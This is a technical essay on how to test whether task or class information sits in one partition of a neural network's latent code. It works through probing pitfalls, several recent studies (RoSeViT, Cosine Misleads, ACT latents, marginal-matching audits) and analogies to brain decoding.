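Two partitions of a code rarely have the same number of coordinates, and the wider one can give higher probe accuracy even when each of its coordinates carries a weaker signal. Suppose the target partition has one coordinate, equal to +1 for one task and −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe reaches 84.1% accuracy. The other partition has sixteen coordinates, each with half the signal and the same amount of independent noise. A probe on any one of them reaches 69.1%, but summing all sixteen multiplies the signal by sixteen and the noise's standard deviation by only four, which raises accuracy to 97.7%.

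The other partition is 13.6 points more accurate than the target when whole partitions are compared, but the target is 15 points more accurate when both are reduced to one coordinate. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how much task information a partition provides in total, while the second measures how concentrated that information is. A claim that the other partition carries no task information is about the total.

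When training examples are scarce, however, a wide partition may score worse on held-out examples than a narrow one with the same information, because its probe has more weights and can memorise the training set.

In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the probe's capacity constant when comparing their system with other models. Their system infers a code for what changed between two video frames and divides it into four groups of 32 coordinates. They reduced each model's code to 128 principal components, the directions along which the code varies most, and then trained a linear probe to predict the robot's movement. They joined all four groups before the reduction, so the results compare whole models rather than partitions. The probe was also trained to predict movement rather than task identity.

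Partitions can also be compared by reducing them to the same number of components, but equal width doesn't make the comparison neutral. A code with four groups of 32 has 128 coordinates, so reducing it to 128 components only rotates it and loses nothing. A wider code loses whatever lies outside its first 128 components. A researcher who matches partitions this way could plot accuracy against the number of components to see whether the partitions' ranking depends on the cut-off.

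Dividing a probe's score by the block's width is a worse remedy. Fu and colleagues probed the two blocks of their robot world model for the robot's physical state. When they added a loss tying the 64-coordinate target block to that state, the share of variance that a linear probe could explain from that block rose from 0.534 to 0.592, while the share for the 192-coordinate complementary block barely changed. They then divided each share by the block's width, found that the target block explained more than twice as much variance per coordinate, and took this as confirmation that the information is concentrated there.

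The complementary block is three times as wide as the target block. If both had explained the same share of the variance, the target block's efficiency, meaning its explained variance per coordinate, would have been three times the complementary block's. A ratio between two and three would mean that the complementary block predicted the physical state better than the target block did. Explained variance also doesn't add up over coordinates. Replacing every coordinate of a block with three copies of itself would cut the block's efficiency to a third without changing what a probe can read from it.

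Differences in scale matter too, as they did in the comparison of DINOv3 with an untrained network. If one partition's coordinates are a hundred times smaller, the probe needs weights a hundred times larger, and a penalty on squared weights becomes ten thousand times as large. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) rescaled every coordinate to the same spread, using only the training examples to set the scale. They called this step essential because probe accuracy otherwise reflected the size of the activations more than how readable the label was. But if a partition has many nearly constant coordinates, rescaling enlarges their noise to the same spread as the useful signals, so it is safer to also choose the penalty separately for each partition.

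### Gaps near the ceiling, and how certain they are

The same difference in signal produces a smaller accuracy gap when accuracy is near 100%. With two tasks and one noisy coordinate, increasing the signal from 0.5 to 1.5 times the noise raises accuracy from 69.1% to 93.3%, a gain of 24 points. Increasing it from 2.5 to 3.5 times the noise raises accuracy from 99.4% to 99.98%, a gain of about 0.6 points. Two partitions that both score above 99% may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they represent the task, despite the small gap in accuracy.

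Ratios of error rates have the opposite weakness. Raising accuracy from 99.4% to 99.98% cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, but on 500 test examples the difference is about three mistakes. When accuracy is near 100%, it is more informative to compare losses, count the examples each probe needs, as description length does, or use a label that is harder to predict.

Both probes classify the same examples and often fail on the same ones, so the uncertainty of the accuracy gap depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the probes reach 92% and 90% on 500 independent examples. If their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the two-point gap would be 1.8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. But if they disagree on only 14 examples, and the probe on the target partition is right on 12 of them, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the gap is nearly three times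 that. For robot data, the calculation should count whole trajectories instead of frames.

This still covers only one trained network. Retraining the probe or drawing new test examples doesn't show whether the same architecture would encode the task in the same partition if trained from a new random start. Yang and colleagues averaged their mutual information estimates over four seeds, but the seeds varied the data sample and the estimator's training, not the network under study. They also shuffled the pairing between codes and movements at test time, and the estimates from all three of their estimators fell towards zero. This rules out an estimator that finds dependence where there is none, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary between networks. Supporting a claim about an architecture requires measuring the gap in several trained networks.

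### RoSeViT's rule tokens and grid tokens

RoSeViT, Liu and Shang's vision model for solving puzzles, illustrates the argument well because its designers built the division into the model, probed both sides and tested whether the network depends on it. The puzzles come from ARC, a collection of tasks that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

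The model has five controller tokens. One is a task token, a vector learned separately for each task, and the other four are context tokens, one per demonstration. To compute a context token, the model encodes both grids of a demonstration, subtracts the first encoding from the second, pools the differences and passes the result through a small network. The 1,024 workspace tokens come from the new grid, one for each two-by-two patch of cells.

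Liu and Shang trained linear probes to identify which of 400 training rules the demonstrations followed. Chance accuracy was 0.25%. The last column gives the context accuracy divided by the workspace accuracy.

| Layer | Context tokens | Workspace tokens | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% | 33.3% | 30.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 53.8% | 27.7% | 26.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 19.8 | 1.8 |
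| 10 | 30.1% | 16.8% | 13.3 | 1.8 |

The gap in points shrinks by more than half between the first and last rows, while the ratio hardly changes, so whether the separation weakens with depth depends on the measure. The context tokens have higher accuracy at every depth, and none of the accuracies is near the ceiling.

Strict localisation still fails. At layer 1, a probe on the workspace tokens identifies the rule with 33.3% accuracy, which is 133 times chance for 400 equally frequent rules. By Fano's inequality, the tokens therefore carry at least 1.96 of the 8.64 bits needed to identify the rule.

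In the training tasks, the input grid alone gives away the task, so an ordinary probe reaches the ceiling by recognising the grid. Liu and Shang therefore required the probe to recover the task's rule from states "not trivially aligned with appearance", and tested it on held-out pairs. They don't describe the design in more detail. One such design would give the network demonstrations from one task and a grid from another, so that recognising the grid would lead to the wrong answer. Such details determine how far the 33.3% reflects the rule rather than the grid's appearance.

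The probe's input also excludes the task token, because that token is effectively a label for the task and reading it would be circular. However, attention in each block still lets context and workspace tokens draw on the task token, so by layer 1 either group may contain a copy of its content. Running the probe with the task token blanked would show whether it is reading a rule that the network inferred from the demonstrations or a label that the network received.

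The two groups also start with different inputs. The context tokens summarise the demonstrations, which define the rule, while the workspace tokens start with the new grid and receive information about the rule only through attention. The context tokens therefore have an advantage at layer 1 that does not come from learned separation. Probing an untrained RoSeViT would measure this advantage. The fall in context accuracy from 64.1% to 30.1% is consistent with this explanation, since the rule is easiest to decode close to where it enters the model.

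Liu and Shang also don't report how they pooled each group of tokens into a single input for the probe, and this choice could widen or narrow the accuracy gap. Suppose they averaged the tokens, only one token in a group carries the rule, and every token has independent noise of equal size. For the 1,024 workspace tokens, averaging divides the signal by 1,024 and the noise by 32, so the signal becomes 32 times weaker relative to the noise. For the four context tokens, it becomes only twice as weak. If instead every token carries the same signal, averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio 32-fold for the workspace and twofold for the context. Liu and Shang give no spread over seeds for these accuracies, although gaps of 13 to 31 points are unlikely to come from sampling error alone.

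The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where a probe decodes the rule from the context tokens almost twice as accurately as from the workspace tokens. RoSeViT has ten blocks, and after the last one it discards the controllers and computes its answer from the workspace tokens alone. If layer 10 is the output of the last block, the context tokens there can no longer affect the answer.

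To test whether the network uses the controllers, Liu and Shang changed them at the input and left the rest of the network unchanged. On held-out pairs from the training tasks, the intact model produced exactly the right grid 81.3% of the time. This fell to 0.0% with all controllers set to zero, 4.3% with only the task token set to zero, 5.5% with only the context tokens set to zero, and 2.9% with the controllers from a different task.

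Zeroing alone doesn't distinguish RoSeViT from an ordinary transformer. A comparison model of the same size, with a task token but no separate route for it, also fell from 77.9% to 0.0% without its task token. Liu and Shang rely more on the test with controllers from the wrong task, and conclude from it that the model follows its controllers rather than the grid. The 2.9% accuracy in that test shows that the model stopped applying the right rule, but not that it applied the other task's rule. To show that, they would need to count how often its output matched the other rule's answer.

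The results change on new puzzles, where the procedure first trains the model further on each puzzle's own demonstrations. With its controllers intact, RoSeViT solved 56.3% of 400 unseen puzzles in each of two runs. With the same adapted weights but the controllers set to zero, it solved 43.3% and 43.0%. The comparison model lost 2.5 points on average when its task token was set to zero. RoSeViT thus depends more on its controllers, but it still solves about three quarters as many puzzles without them. The new grid doesn't specify the rule, so the further training must have stored much of it in the weights. A rule stored in the weights is in neither partition, so comparing probes on the two partitions could not locate it.

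Liu and Shang therefore conclude only that the network uses and needs the controller route, and uses it in a way specific to the rule. They don't conclude that the design keeps the rule out of the workspace, because the probe found it there. They also note in their theoretical argument that if workspace tokens can store the rule themselves, the two groups may hold it redundantly. Their claim that the workspace can't replace the controllers fits the training tasks well but the adapted model less well.

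### Answers in *Cosine Misleads*

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two positions in a model that answers questions about images. They probed for the correct answer, one of four letters, rather than for a task. Before answering, the model produces a series of latent vectors trained to match encoded regions of the image. One probe read the last of these vectors, which the model feeds back to itself as input, and the other read the state from which the model produces the first token of its answer.

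They trained five variants of the model and tested them on 191 questions.

| Training variant | Probe on answer state | Probe on latent vector | Gap in points | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1% | 32.5% | 36.6 | 70.2% |
| Noise added to the latent inputs | 66.0% | 41.9% | 24.1 | 71.7% |
| Matching loss dropped midway | 64.9% | 33.0% | 31.9 | 69.6% |
| Latents in two stages | 50.2% | 35.6% | 14.6 | 57.1% |
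| Latents in three stages | 48.7% | 34.6% | 14.1 | 57.1% |

They give chance as 25%, but the correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A would score 37.2%. Four of the five probes on the latent vector score below that, and the fifth exceeds it by little more than its standard error of 3.9 points. This strengthens the finding that a linear probe can't read the answer from the latent vector. It also makes the accuracy gaps harder to interpret, because for four of the probes, part of the gap is how far they scored below always answering A.

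The answer state comes after the latent vector and leads directly to the answer, so a probe on it was bound to do about as well as the model. Across the five variants, the correlation with the model's accuracy is 0.98 for this probe and 0.20 for the probe on the latent vector. The gap therefore varies mostly with the model's accuracy. A model that answered badly would have a small gap even if its latent vectors contained nothing about the answer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues report both accuracies alongside the gap.

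The label was also partly readable from the question tokens. A probe on their average reached between 43.9% and 62.2% accuracy, depending on the variant. The highest figure came from the variant whose matching loss was dropped midway, where the answer state reached 64.9%, a difference within the error of the two figures. Conditional probing would suit this case because it measures what the answer state adds for a probe that already has the question tokens.

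In the variant with added noise, the probe on the answer state was badly calibrated. It was right 66.0% of the time, but its loss was 1.307 nats, higher than the labels' entropy of 1.267 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss therefore gives a lower bound of zero on the information about the labels, while Fano's inequality applied to the accuracy gives at least 0.36 bits. Each probe had 2,048 coordinates and only about 153 training examples, so overconfidence is a likely cause, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a smoother code.

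They also tested whether the model needs its latent vectors by setting them to zero, adding noise to them or replacing them with those from another question. None of these changes moved accuracy by much more than four points, and zeroing the latents of the three-stage variant raised it by 2.1 points. Both the probes and the interventions indicate that the latent vectors contribute little to the answer.

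Zhang and colleagues also report that variants with larger gaps lose more accuracy when small noise disturbs their latents, with a correlation of −0.93 between the gap and the change in accuracy. But there are only five variants, and they treat their correlations as descriptive. The largest loss from zeroing, 2.6 points, is only five questions out of 191. The pattern is too fragile to justify using a gap in place of an intervention.

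### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists similarly compare decoding accuracy between brain regions, but recording quality differs from region to region. In 2018, Bhandari, Gagne and Badre asked whether information is harder to decode from prefrontal cortex with functional MRI, which measures blood flow. If it is, low accuracy there may reflect the limits of the measurement rather than an absence of information.

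*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* shows how much decoding accuracy depends on the measuring instrument. The researchers decoded whether a face looked left, right or straight ahead, so chance is about 33% if the three directions are equally frequent. In posterior regions, accuracy was about 95% with electrodes inside the skull, 75% with magnetic sensors outside the head, and 45% with functional MRI. Averaging several trials before decoding also raised the first two figures. The differences in accuracy can't all reflect how much those regions represent about faces.

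In prefrontal regions, the researchers could not decode the orientation from the electrodes or functional MRI, but decoding from the magnetic sensors reached 35% accuracy, slightly above chance. They note that signals from posterior regions may have leaked into that measurement. This leakage happens between the brain and the sensor. It does not affect a probe on a network whose code is available in full, because the probe reads the partition directly, but attention can still move information between partitions inside the network.

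The researchers also tested for absence directly rather than inferring it from their failure to decode. For the electrode data, they computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the results 5 to 9 times more probable if prefrontal regions carried no decodable orientation than if they did. With functional MRI, between 34% and 55% of prefrontal locations showed evidence of absence, only 1% to 9% showed evidence of presence, and the rest were inconclusive. The same calculation would be useful for a latent-code partition whose accuracy is near chance.

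High accuracy alone does not show that a partition represents task identity. *The Role of Prefrontal Cortex in Working Memory* points out that one could in principle decode the orientation of lines from the retina, although no single retinal neuron represents orientation, because the decoder can compute it from the pattern of light. The review also considers the opposite error, in which standard sampling misses neurons that represent a feature because they occupy a small subregion. Averaging 1,024 tokens could similarly hide the rule if only a few of them carry it.

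*Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control* tested whether a shortcut could explain differences in decoding accuracy between brain regions. Different symbols told people to attend to the left or the right, so a decoder for early visual regions might have been decoding the symbol rather than the direction of attention. The study therefore added trials in which a single symbol told people to choose a side themselves. Decoding still beat chance in every visual region examined, and accuracy still fell from early to later regions, even though there were half as many of these trials. The different symbols therefore can't explain the decline, but a weaker or noisier signal in the later regions still could.

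## Showing that the other partition does not carry the task

If a probe can predict the task from the other partition well above chance, task identity is not strictly localised, but chance accuracy isn't enough to show that it is. Showing localisation requires evidence that the other partition contains no task information, and most methods of training or checking a divided code provide less of that evidence than people tend to assume.

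### Testing both halves of a code

Reporting a classifier's accuracy on both parts of a code goes back to work on *disentangling*, which means giving different sources of variation in the data their own parts of the code. In 2016, Mathieu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one part for a *specified* factor, such as which digit an image shows, and another for the *unspecified* factors, such as slant and stroke width. They had labels only for the specified factor. The risk with this design is that the decoder, which rebuilds the image, may use only the unspecified part.

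*Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2018) modelled its evaluation on that work. Jha and colleagues trained a separate two-layer classifier on each part. Complete separation would give perfect accuracy on the specified part and near-chance accuracy on the unspecified part. They tested their own model, that of Mathieu and colleagues, and one that Szabó and colleagues published in 2017. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on the unspecified part, then on the specified part.

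| Model | Handwritten digits | Game characters | LineMod objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | 96.1% / 98.5% | 99.6% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 66.8% / 98.5% | 12.0% / 96.8% | 89.2% / 100% |
| Jha and colleagues | 17.6% / 98.4% | 11.5% / 97.2% | 57.2% / 99.9% |

The second column of figures is nearly the same for all three models, so the first is the one to compare. On the digits, the model of Mathieu and colleagues has a gap of 32 points, yet a classifier can still identify two digits in three from the unspecified part, which was not supposed to hold digit identity. LineMod has 15 objects, so chance is about 7%, but accuracy from the unspecified part is 57% even for the best model. By Fano's inequality, that part therefore carries at least 1.29 of the 3.91 bits needed to identify the object. Only the game characters give accuracy close to chance, which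 is near 10% if the ten broad classes Jha and colleagues sorted them into were equally common. When both parts of their digit model grew from 16 to 64 coordinates, accuracy from the unspecified part rose from 17.6% to 26.6%.

Szabó and colleagues' model shows almost no gap in probe accuracy between the two parts of its code, yet it made convincing new images by combining one image's specified part with another's unspecified part. Jha and colleagues infer that its decoder had learned to ignore the digit information that the unspecified part still contained.

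Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, tested for leaks by predicting the class from the content code, which is meant to hold everything except the class, and the content from the class code. DrNet, an older model, passed the first test on a set of toy photographs, with accuracy below 1%. But they could predict the viewing angle from its class code with 78% accuracy, where chance was 5%. When they ran the model of Jha and colleagues on images of cars, they could predict the car model from the content code with 8% accuracy (chance was below 1%) and the viewpoint from the class code with 80% accuracy (chance was 1%).

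In every test of Gabbay and Hoshen's own method, LORD, a classifier identified the class from the content codes only at chance. LORD has no encoder during the main stage of training. All images of a class share a single vector as their class code, so it can't hold anything that differs between them. Each image's content code starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it directly. An encoder with random weights, by contrast, already passes on information about the class, as untrained networks generally do, and training then has to remove it. When Gabbay and Hoshen used an encoder for the content codes and left the rest of the method unchanged, a classifier could identify the car model from those codes 22% of the time.

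Each of these papers found the least leakage in its own model, and later measurements of LORD were less favorable, as described below.

### How training tries to empty a partition

The most direct method is an *adversary*, a classifier trained alongside the network to predict the label from the other partition, while the encoder is trained to raise the classifier's loss. If the adversary reached the lowest loss that its family V of classifiers allows, and that loss equalled the entropy of the labels, the partition would hold no usable information for V. In practice the adversary takes only a few steps for each change in the encoder. Its accuracy may therefore end at chance either because the information is gone or because the encoder now represents it in a form the adversary has not yet learned to use.

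In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg showed that the second explanation is often the right one. They trained encoders on Twitter messages for tasks such as predicting sentiment, with an adversary that tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. After training, the adversary's accuracy on held-out messages was at chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its output, which predicted the same attributes substantially better than chance. Larger adversaries, and several at once, reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. The adversary's final accuracy is therefore not evidence that the information is absent. Testing for absence requires a fresh probe, preferably from a larger family of classifiers, because training can lead the encoder to store the information in a form that the adversary's family can't decode. The country label in BlueDot's puzzle survived training against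 a linear classifier in this way.

Some researchers leave class information in the other partition and train the decoder to ignore it. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination via Leakage Filtering*, compared this approach with an adversarial model. (They call the class "content" and the rest "style", the reverse of Gabbay and Hoshen's usage of "content".) Their *leakage filtering* combines the style code of one image with the class code of another and checks the result. If both images belong to the same class, the output should match the one that supplied the style. If they belong to different classes, a separate class encoder should place the output near the image that supplied the class and far from the other. They trained a digit classifier only on generated images and tested it on real ones. It gave the correct digit a higher average probability when trained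 on images from leakage filtering than when trained on images from the adversarial model. A probe may well find the class in the style code of a network trained with leakage filtering, but that would not mean the design had failed.

Another common method matches the partition to a *prior*, a fixed distribution that has nothing to do with the label, usually a standard normal one. A variational autoencoder does this separately for every input. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate, the network draws a random code from that distribution, and training penalises the distribution's divergence from the prior. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log q/p over draws from q, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. As Hoffman and Johnson showed in 2016, the average penalty for a partition B splits into two parts:

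average penalty = I(X;B) + KL(q(B)‖p(B))

Here X is the input, q(B) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and p(B) is the prior. Neither part can be negative, and B can't hold more information about the task than about the input, so

I(B;T) ≤ I(X;B) ≤ average penalty

This guarantee holds for every possible probe, but it is useful only when the partition carries almost no information. Identifying one of ten equally frequent tasks takes 2.30 nats, so a partition with a penalty above 2.30 nats could still fully identify the task. A partition that describes a whole scene will have a penalty far above that.

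The penalty also doesn't control which information is dropped. When Gabbay and Hoshen used it on a content code of 128 coordinates, 126 of them collapsed to the prior and carried no information. The other two had large means and very little spread, so they could still easily encode the class. Gabbay and Hoshen replaced this penalty with noise of a fixed size and a penalty on large values. Fixed noise limits how much each coordinate can hold, but if the signal is as strong as the noise, 128 coordinates can still carry up to 64 bits, and identifying one of ten tasks takes only 3.32 bits.

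*Linear erasure* edits a code after training. The best-known method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. Since a linear probe learns nothing from a code whose average is the same for every task, LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average code over all tasks. The matrix W rescales the code so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled task averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For K tasks this removes at most K − 1 directions.

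The guarantee covers only the loss of linear probes, not their accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in task 1, while in task 2 it is −1 in 90% of cases and +9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate alone and a linear probe trained on cross-entropy ignores it. Yet a threshold at −0.5 separates the tasks with 95% accuracy, and a later layer of the network, which is not limited to linear functions, could learn to apply it. The averages are also estimated from a finite sample, so they will be only approximately equal on new examples.

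Sparsity penalties come with a different kind of theorem. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, ask when a model must separate the variables on which a task depends, such as the position of a gripper, from those on which it doesn't, such as the lighting. Their result is about *identifiability*: with unlimited data, any model that fits the observations and meets the conditions has to arrive at the same separation. It assumes the following:

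- Each observation is a smooth and invertible function of the true variables s, though nobody needs to know the function.
- The tasks are known or independently inferred, and each is a function of s. Task i depends on variable j wherever the derivative of one with respect to the other is not zero.
- These derivatives vary enough between inputs to reveal every dependence, and no dependence cancels out when someone rewrites the true variables in terms of the estimated ones.
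- The estimated model has no more dependences between tasks and variables than the true one. A sparsity penalty is meant to bring this about.

Then, up to a reordering, the estimated variables for a task are an invertible function of only the true variables for that task.

The theorem guarantees that the target partition is not contaminated by other variables, but it allows the other partition to contain information about the task variables. For example, if there are two true variables, s₁ and s₂, and the only task depends on s₁, a model with variables s₁ and s₁ + s₂ fits the observations equally well. This model meets all the theorem's conditions, since its task depends only on s₁, as in the true model, yet its second variable carries information about s₁. The theorem also concerns the variables that matter for a task rather than the label that identifies the task. Lighting may be irrelevant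 to every task and still differ between tasks, so a partition that encodes lighting could carry information about task identity.

In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the estimated task variables predicted the true task variables well and the irrelevant variables poorly, as the theorem implies. To show that only the estimated task variables carry the task, one would also have to run the same test on the remaining latent variables.

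### An audit of codes that match their prior

Many autoencoders drop the penalty on individual inputs and match only the pooled distribution of codes q(B) to the prior. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) begins by proving that this can't guarantee that an image's class stays out of the part of the code meant for style.

Let the style code B follow the standard normal distribution exactly. Divide its space into K regions that each have probability 1/K, and let an image's class be the number of the region its code falls in. Naming the regions doesn't move any of the codes, so B still matches the prior perfectly, and every measure of the mismatch is zero. But B now determines the class, so H(T|B) = 0 and

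I(B;T) = H(T) − H(T|B) = log K

which is the largest value possible. With two classes and one coordinate, the class could simply be the sign of the coordinate. Bach and colleagues don't claim that real networks learn such codes. The proof shows only that no statistic computed from the pooled codes, without the labels, can rule them out.

They then work out what a divided code needs for its intended use. To generate a new image of class k, one draws the class code A from a prior for that class, draws the style code B from the general prior, and decodes the pair. The decoder has learned only from pairs that came from the same real image. The mismatch between the two situations is

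M = average over T of KL(q(A,B|T) ‖ p(A|T) p(B))

The ratio inside this divergence is a product of four simpler ratios:

[q(A,B|T) / (q(A|T) q(B|T))] × [q(A|T) / p(A|T)] × [q(B|T) / q(B)] × [q(B) / p(B)]

The intermediate terms cancel. Taking logarithms and averaging turns the product into a sum:

M = I(A;B|T) + average KL(q(A|T)‖p(A|T)) + I(B;T) + KL(q(B)‖p(B))

From right to left, the four terms measure the mismatch between the pooled style codes and the prior, the class information in the style code, the mismatch between the class codes and their priors, and the dependence between the two parts within a class. None of the terms can be negative, so M is zero only if all four are zero. Matching the pooled style codes to the prior addresses only the rightmost term. A large M may not cause visible errors, because a decoder may be insensitive to the differences, so Bach and colleagues also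 tested the decoder.

They measured five models on handwritten digits, with chance at 10%. Their measure of prior mismatch, which uses average similarity to compare the pooled codes with random draws from the prior, was close to zero for four models and small for the fifth. A linear probe still predicted the digit with between 74% and 100% accuracy. But four of these models are ordinary autoencoders with a single undivided code, which has to carry the digit because the decoder has no other source of information about what to draw. Their accuracies of 74% to 93% confirm that matching a prior doesn't remove class information, but they don't show leakage into a partition meant to exclude it.

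The fifth model, F-CS-WAE, is a proper test. It has 64 coordinates for the class, trained with the help of labels, and 128 for style. The probe predicted the digit from the style code with 100% accuracy. Bach and colleagues also compared each digit's style codes with the prior separately, and the mismatch was on average 21 times as large as for the pooled codes. Each digit's codes occupied their own region, and together they made up the normal distribution, much as in the proof.

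Sorting the class code's vectors into ten clusters without labels recovered the digits with 99.15% accuracy. But when the researchers asked the model for a particular digit, with a style code drawn from the prior, it produced clear images, only 16% of which showed that digit.

Bach and colleagues found the reason with a *latent swap*. They combined the class code from an image of one digit with the style code from an image of another, decoded the pair, and used a separate classifier, trained only on real images, to classify the decoded image. They did this 100 times for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits. In 96.5% of cases, the decoded image showed the digit from the style image. The decoder was taking the digit almost entirely from the style code, which was not supposed to hold it, even though the digit was also very easy to read from the class code. Probing only the class code would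 therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about this network.

A class code from a 3 and a style code from a 7 form a combination the decoder has never seen, so its behavior on that combination may reveal little about what it normally does. The researchers measured how far the swapped pairs were from the pairs seen in training. Pairs swapped within a digit were 1.2 times as far away as a baseline for single images, and pairs swapped between digits were 2.1 times as far. The researchers then moved the style code gradually from a donor of the same digit to a donor of another. The output changed digit about 38% of the way along, well before the pair was as unusual as a full swap. This weakens the objection but, as they acknowledge, does not rule it out.

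They tried several ways to recover the digit from the style code. The last column of the table shows how strongly the class code and style code depend on each other within a digit, measured by comparing real pairs with pairs shuffled among images of the same digit.

| Added to training | Linear probe on style code | Dependence within a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.0037 |
| Matching each digit's codes to the prior | 42.6% | 0.0043 |
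| Matching in the style of the variational fair autoencoder | 46% | 0.0042 |
| Penalty on dependence between style code and label (HSIC) | 37% | 0.0041 |
| Adversary | 21% | 0.0044 |
| Penalty on dependence between the two codes as well | 40% | 0.0016 |

No method brought the probe's accuracy down to 10%. The adversary came closest, but Elazar and Goldberg's result is a reason to distrust its figure in particular. The probe was fresh, as it should be, but it was linear, and Bach and colleagues don't report a stronger probe on this code.

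Matching each digit's codes to the prior is a sound goal, because if every digit had exactly the same distribution of style codes, the style code would be independent of the digit. The method may be statistically weak, since training compared distributions in batches of 128 images and so had only about 13 codes per comparison to estimate a distribution in 128 dimensions. Even so, it raised the share of requests that produced the correct digit from 16% to 66%.

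The distance between the digits' mean style codes can be misleading on its own. A weaker version of the same penalty cut the average distance from 6.21 to 2.12, but the linear probe still scored 99.3%. Evidently, either the codes had also become more tightly clustered around their means, or the remaining distance was still enough to separate the digits.

Only the last method in the table reduced the dependence within a digit. It cut the dependence from 0.0038 to 0.0017 on average over five training runs, so the reduction is not an accident of one run. Most other figures in the audit, including the probe accuracies in the table, come from a single run each.

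The researchers also varied the model's design. On digits, no change lowered the probe's accuracy below 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shrinking the style code lowered it from 86.9% to 44.0%, still more than four times chance. They also reran several earlier methods for dividing a code, including LORD and leakage filtering. For those two methods, linear probes on the style code scored between 15% and 40% across both image sets, whereas Gabbay and Hoshen had reported chance-level results for LORD on other images. This is one run of someone else's implementation, but it suggests that a method that empties a partition on one dataset may not do so on another.

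Bach and colleagues corrected the generated images without removing class information from the style code. When they drew the style code from a distribution fitted to the requested digit, the model produced the right digit 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the same method produced the right class only 41% of the time, while reusing the style codes of real images from the requested class raised this to 88%. A model can therefore produce the right class on request even when both partitions carry class information.

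### The same tests with tasks as labels

The labels in the audit are image classes, but the proof and the decomposition require only a two-part code and a label with K equally frequent values. Every step still holds with "task" in place of "digit", the target partition in place of A, and the other partition in place of B. A robot model's scene code could therefore match a normal distribution perfectly and still have a separate region for each task.

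If the scene code carries the task and the later layers rely on it, replacing the target partition with that of "put the plate on the stove" may not stop the robot from putting the bowl in the drawer, its original task. The test combines the target partition from a run of one task with the other partition from a run of another, in a scene where both tasks are possible, and records which task the robot attempts. RoSeViT's workspace tokens would be a natural candidate for this test, since a linear probe can identify the rule from them a third of the time at the first layer.

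These percentages don't apply to other setups, because how much of the label ends up in the wrong partition depends on the data, the widths and the training. The amount differed widely even between digits and photographs.

### Positive controls for a failed probe

If a probe on the other partition scores 10% with ten equally common tasks, it does no better than chance. The partition may lack task information, or the probe may have had too few examples, a poor learning rate or a bug in its labels. A *positive control* tests the method on a case where the information is known to be present. If the method fails there too, its failure on the other partition is not evidence that the information is absent.

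*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) used several such controls on ACT, a popular method for teaching robots from demonstrations. During training, an encoder compresses the next 100 actions of a demonstration into a latent code of 32 coordinates, which is supposed to capture the demonstrator's style. The rest of the network reconstructs the actions from this code, the camera images and the joint positions. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstration to encode, so ACT sets the code to zero.

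Kang measured how much the code helps by comparing the reconstruction error with the code to the error with zeros in its place:

benefit = (E_zero − E_code) / E_zero

When a robot handed over a cube, the benefit was close to zero at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 10. The same measurement found a benefit of 14.4% on the task of pushing a block across a table, and 84% on the cube task when Kang removed the penalty. The method can evidently detect a useful code, so the near-zero results are evidence that the code was not useful under the penalty.

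Kang then tested what the unpenalised code contained by training probes on it to predict properties of a whole demonstration, such as its speed, smoothness and length. The best probe explained 0.2% of the variance in held-out demonstrations. As a control, Kang used the same code and the same split to predict the average speed of the 100 actions the encoder had just processed, and that probe explained 61% of the variance.

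This control shows that the code, the software and the split were in order, but not that the probe could have learned a property of a whole demonstration. There were only 50 demonstrations, so such a property has at most 50 independent values to learn from and test on, whereas each demonstration contains many stretches of 100 actions.

In an experiment that comes closer to what is needed, Kang generated 50 demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether the robot handed over the cube high or low, and trained a classifier to recover the choice from the code. The classifier was right every time without the penalty and between 57% and 73% of the time with it, where guessing gives 50%. The label, the number of demonstrations and the classifier were the same in both cases and only the code differed, so a shortage of examples can't explain the lower accuracy. But the lower figures are not clearly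 a null result. Even if all 50 demonstrations had been test cases, the standard error would be about seven points, so 57% is compatible with guessing but 73% is hard to explain by chance.

The classifier received the encoder's mean, while the rest of the network receives a random draw around it. If the means for the two choices differ slightly and the noise is large, a classifier can pick up a difference that the network could hardly use. A probe on a partition with added noise should therefore receive the same input as the later layers. Bach and colleagues also probed and swapped means, which may have made the leak in their noisy codes look somewhat larger than it was for the decoder.

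The firmest evidence in Kang's study that the code lacks task information is its average divergence from the prior, which was 0.0021 nats on human demonstrations at the lowest penalty weight, 0.001. By the inequality for variational autoencoders, the sampled code can't carry more information than that about anything, including untested labels. Learning the outcome of a fair coin flip takes 0.693 nats, over 300 times as much. Probe accuracy can't provide such an upper limit, but the limit is this low only when the code is nearly empty.

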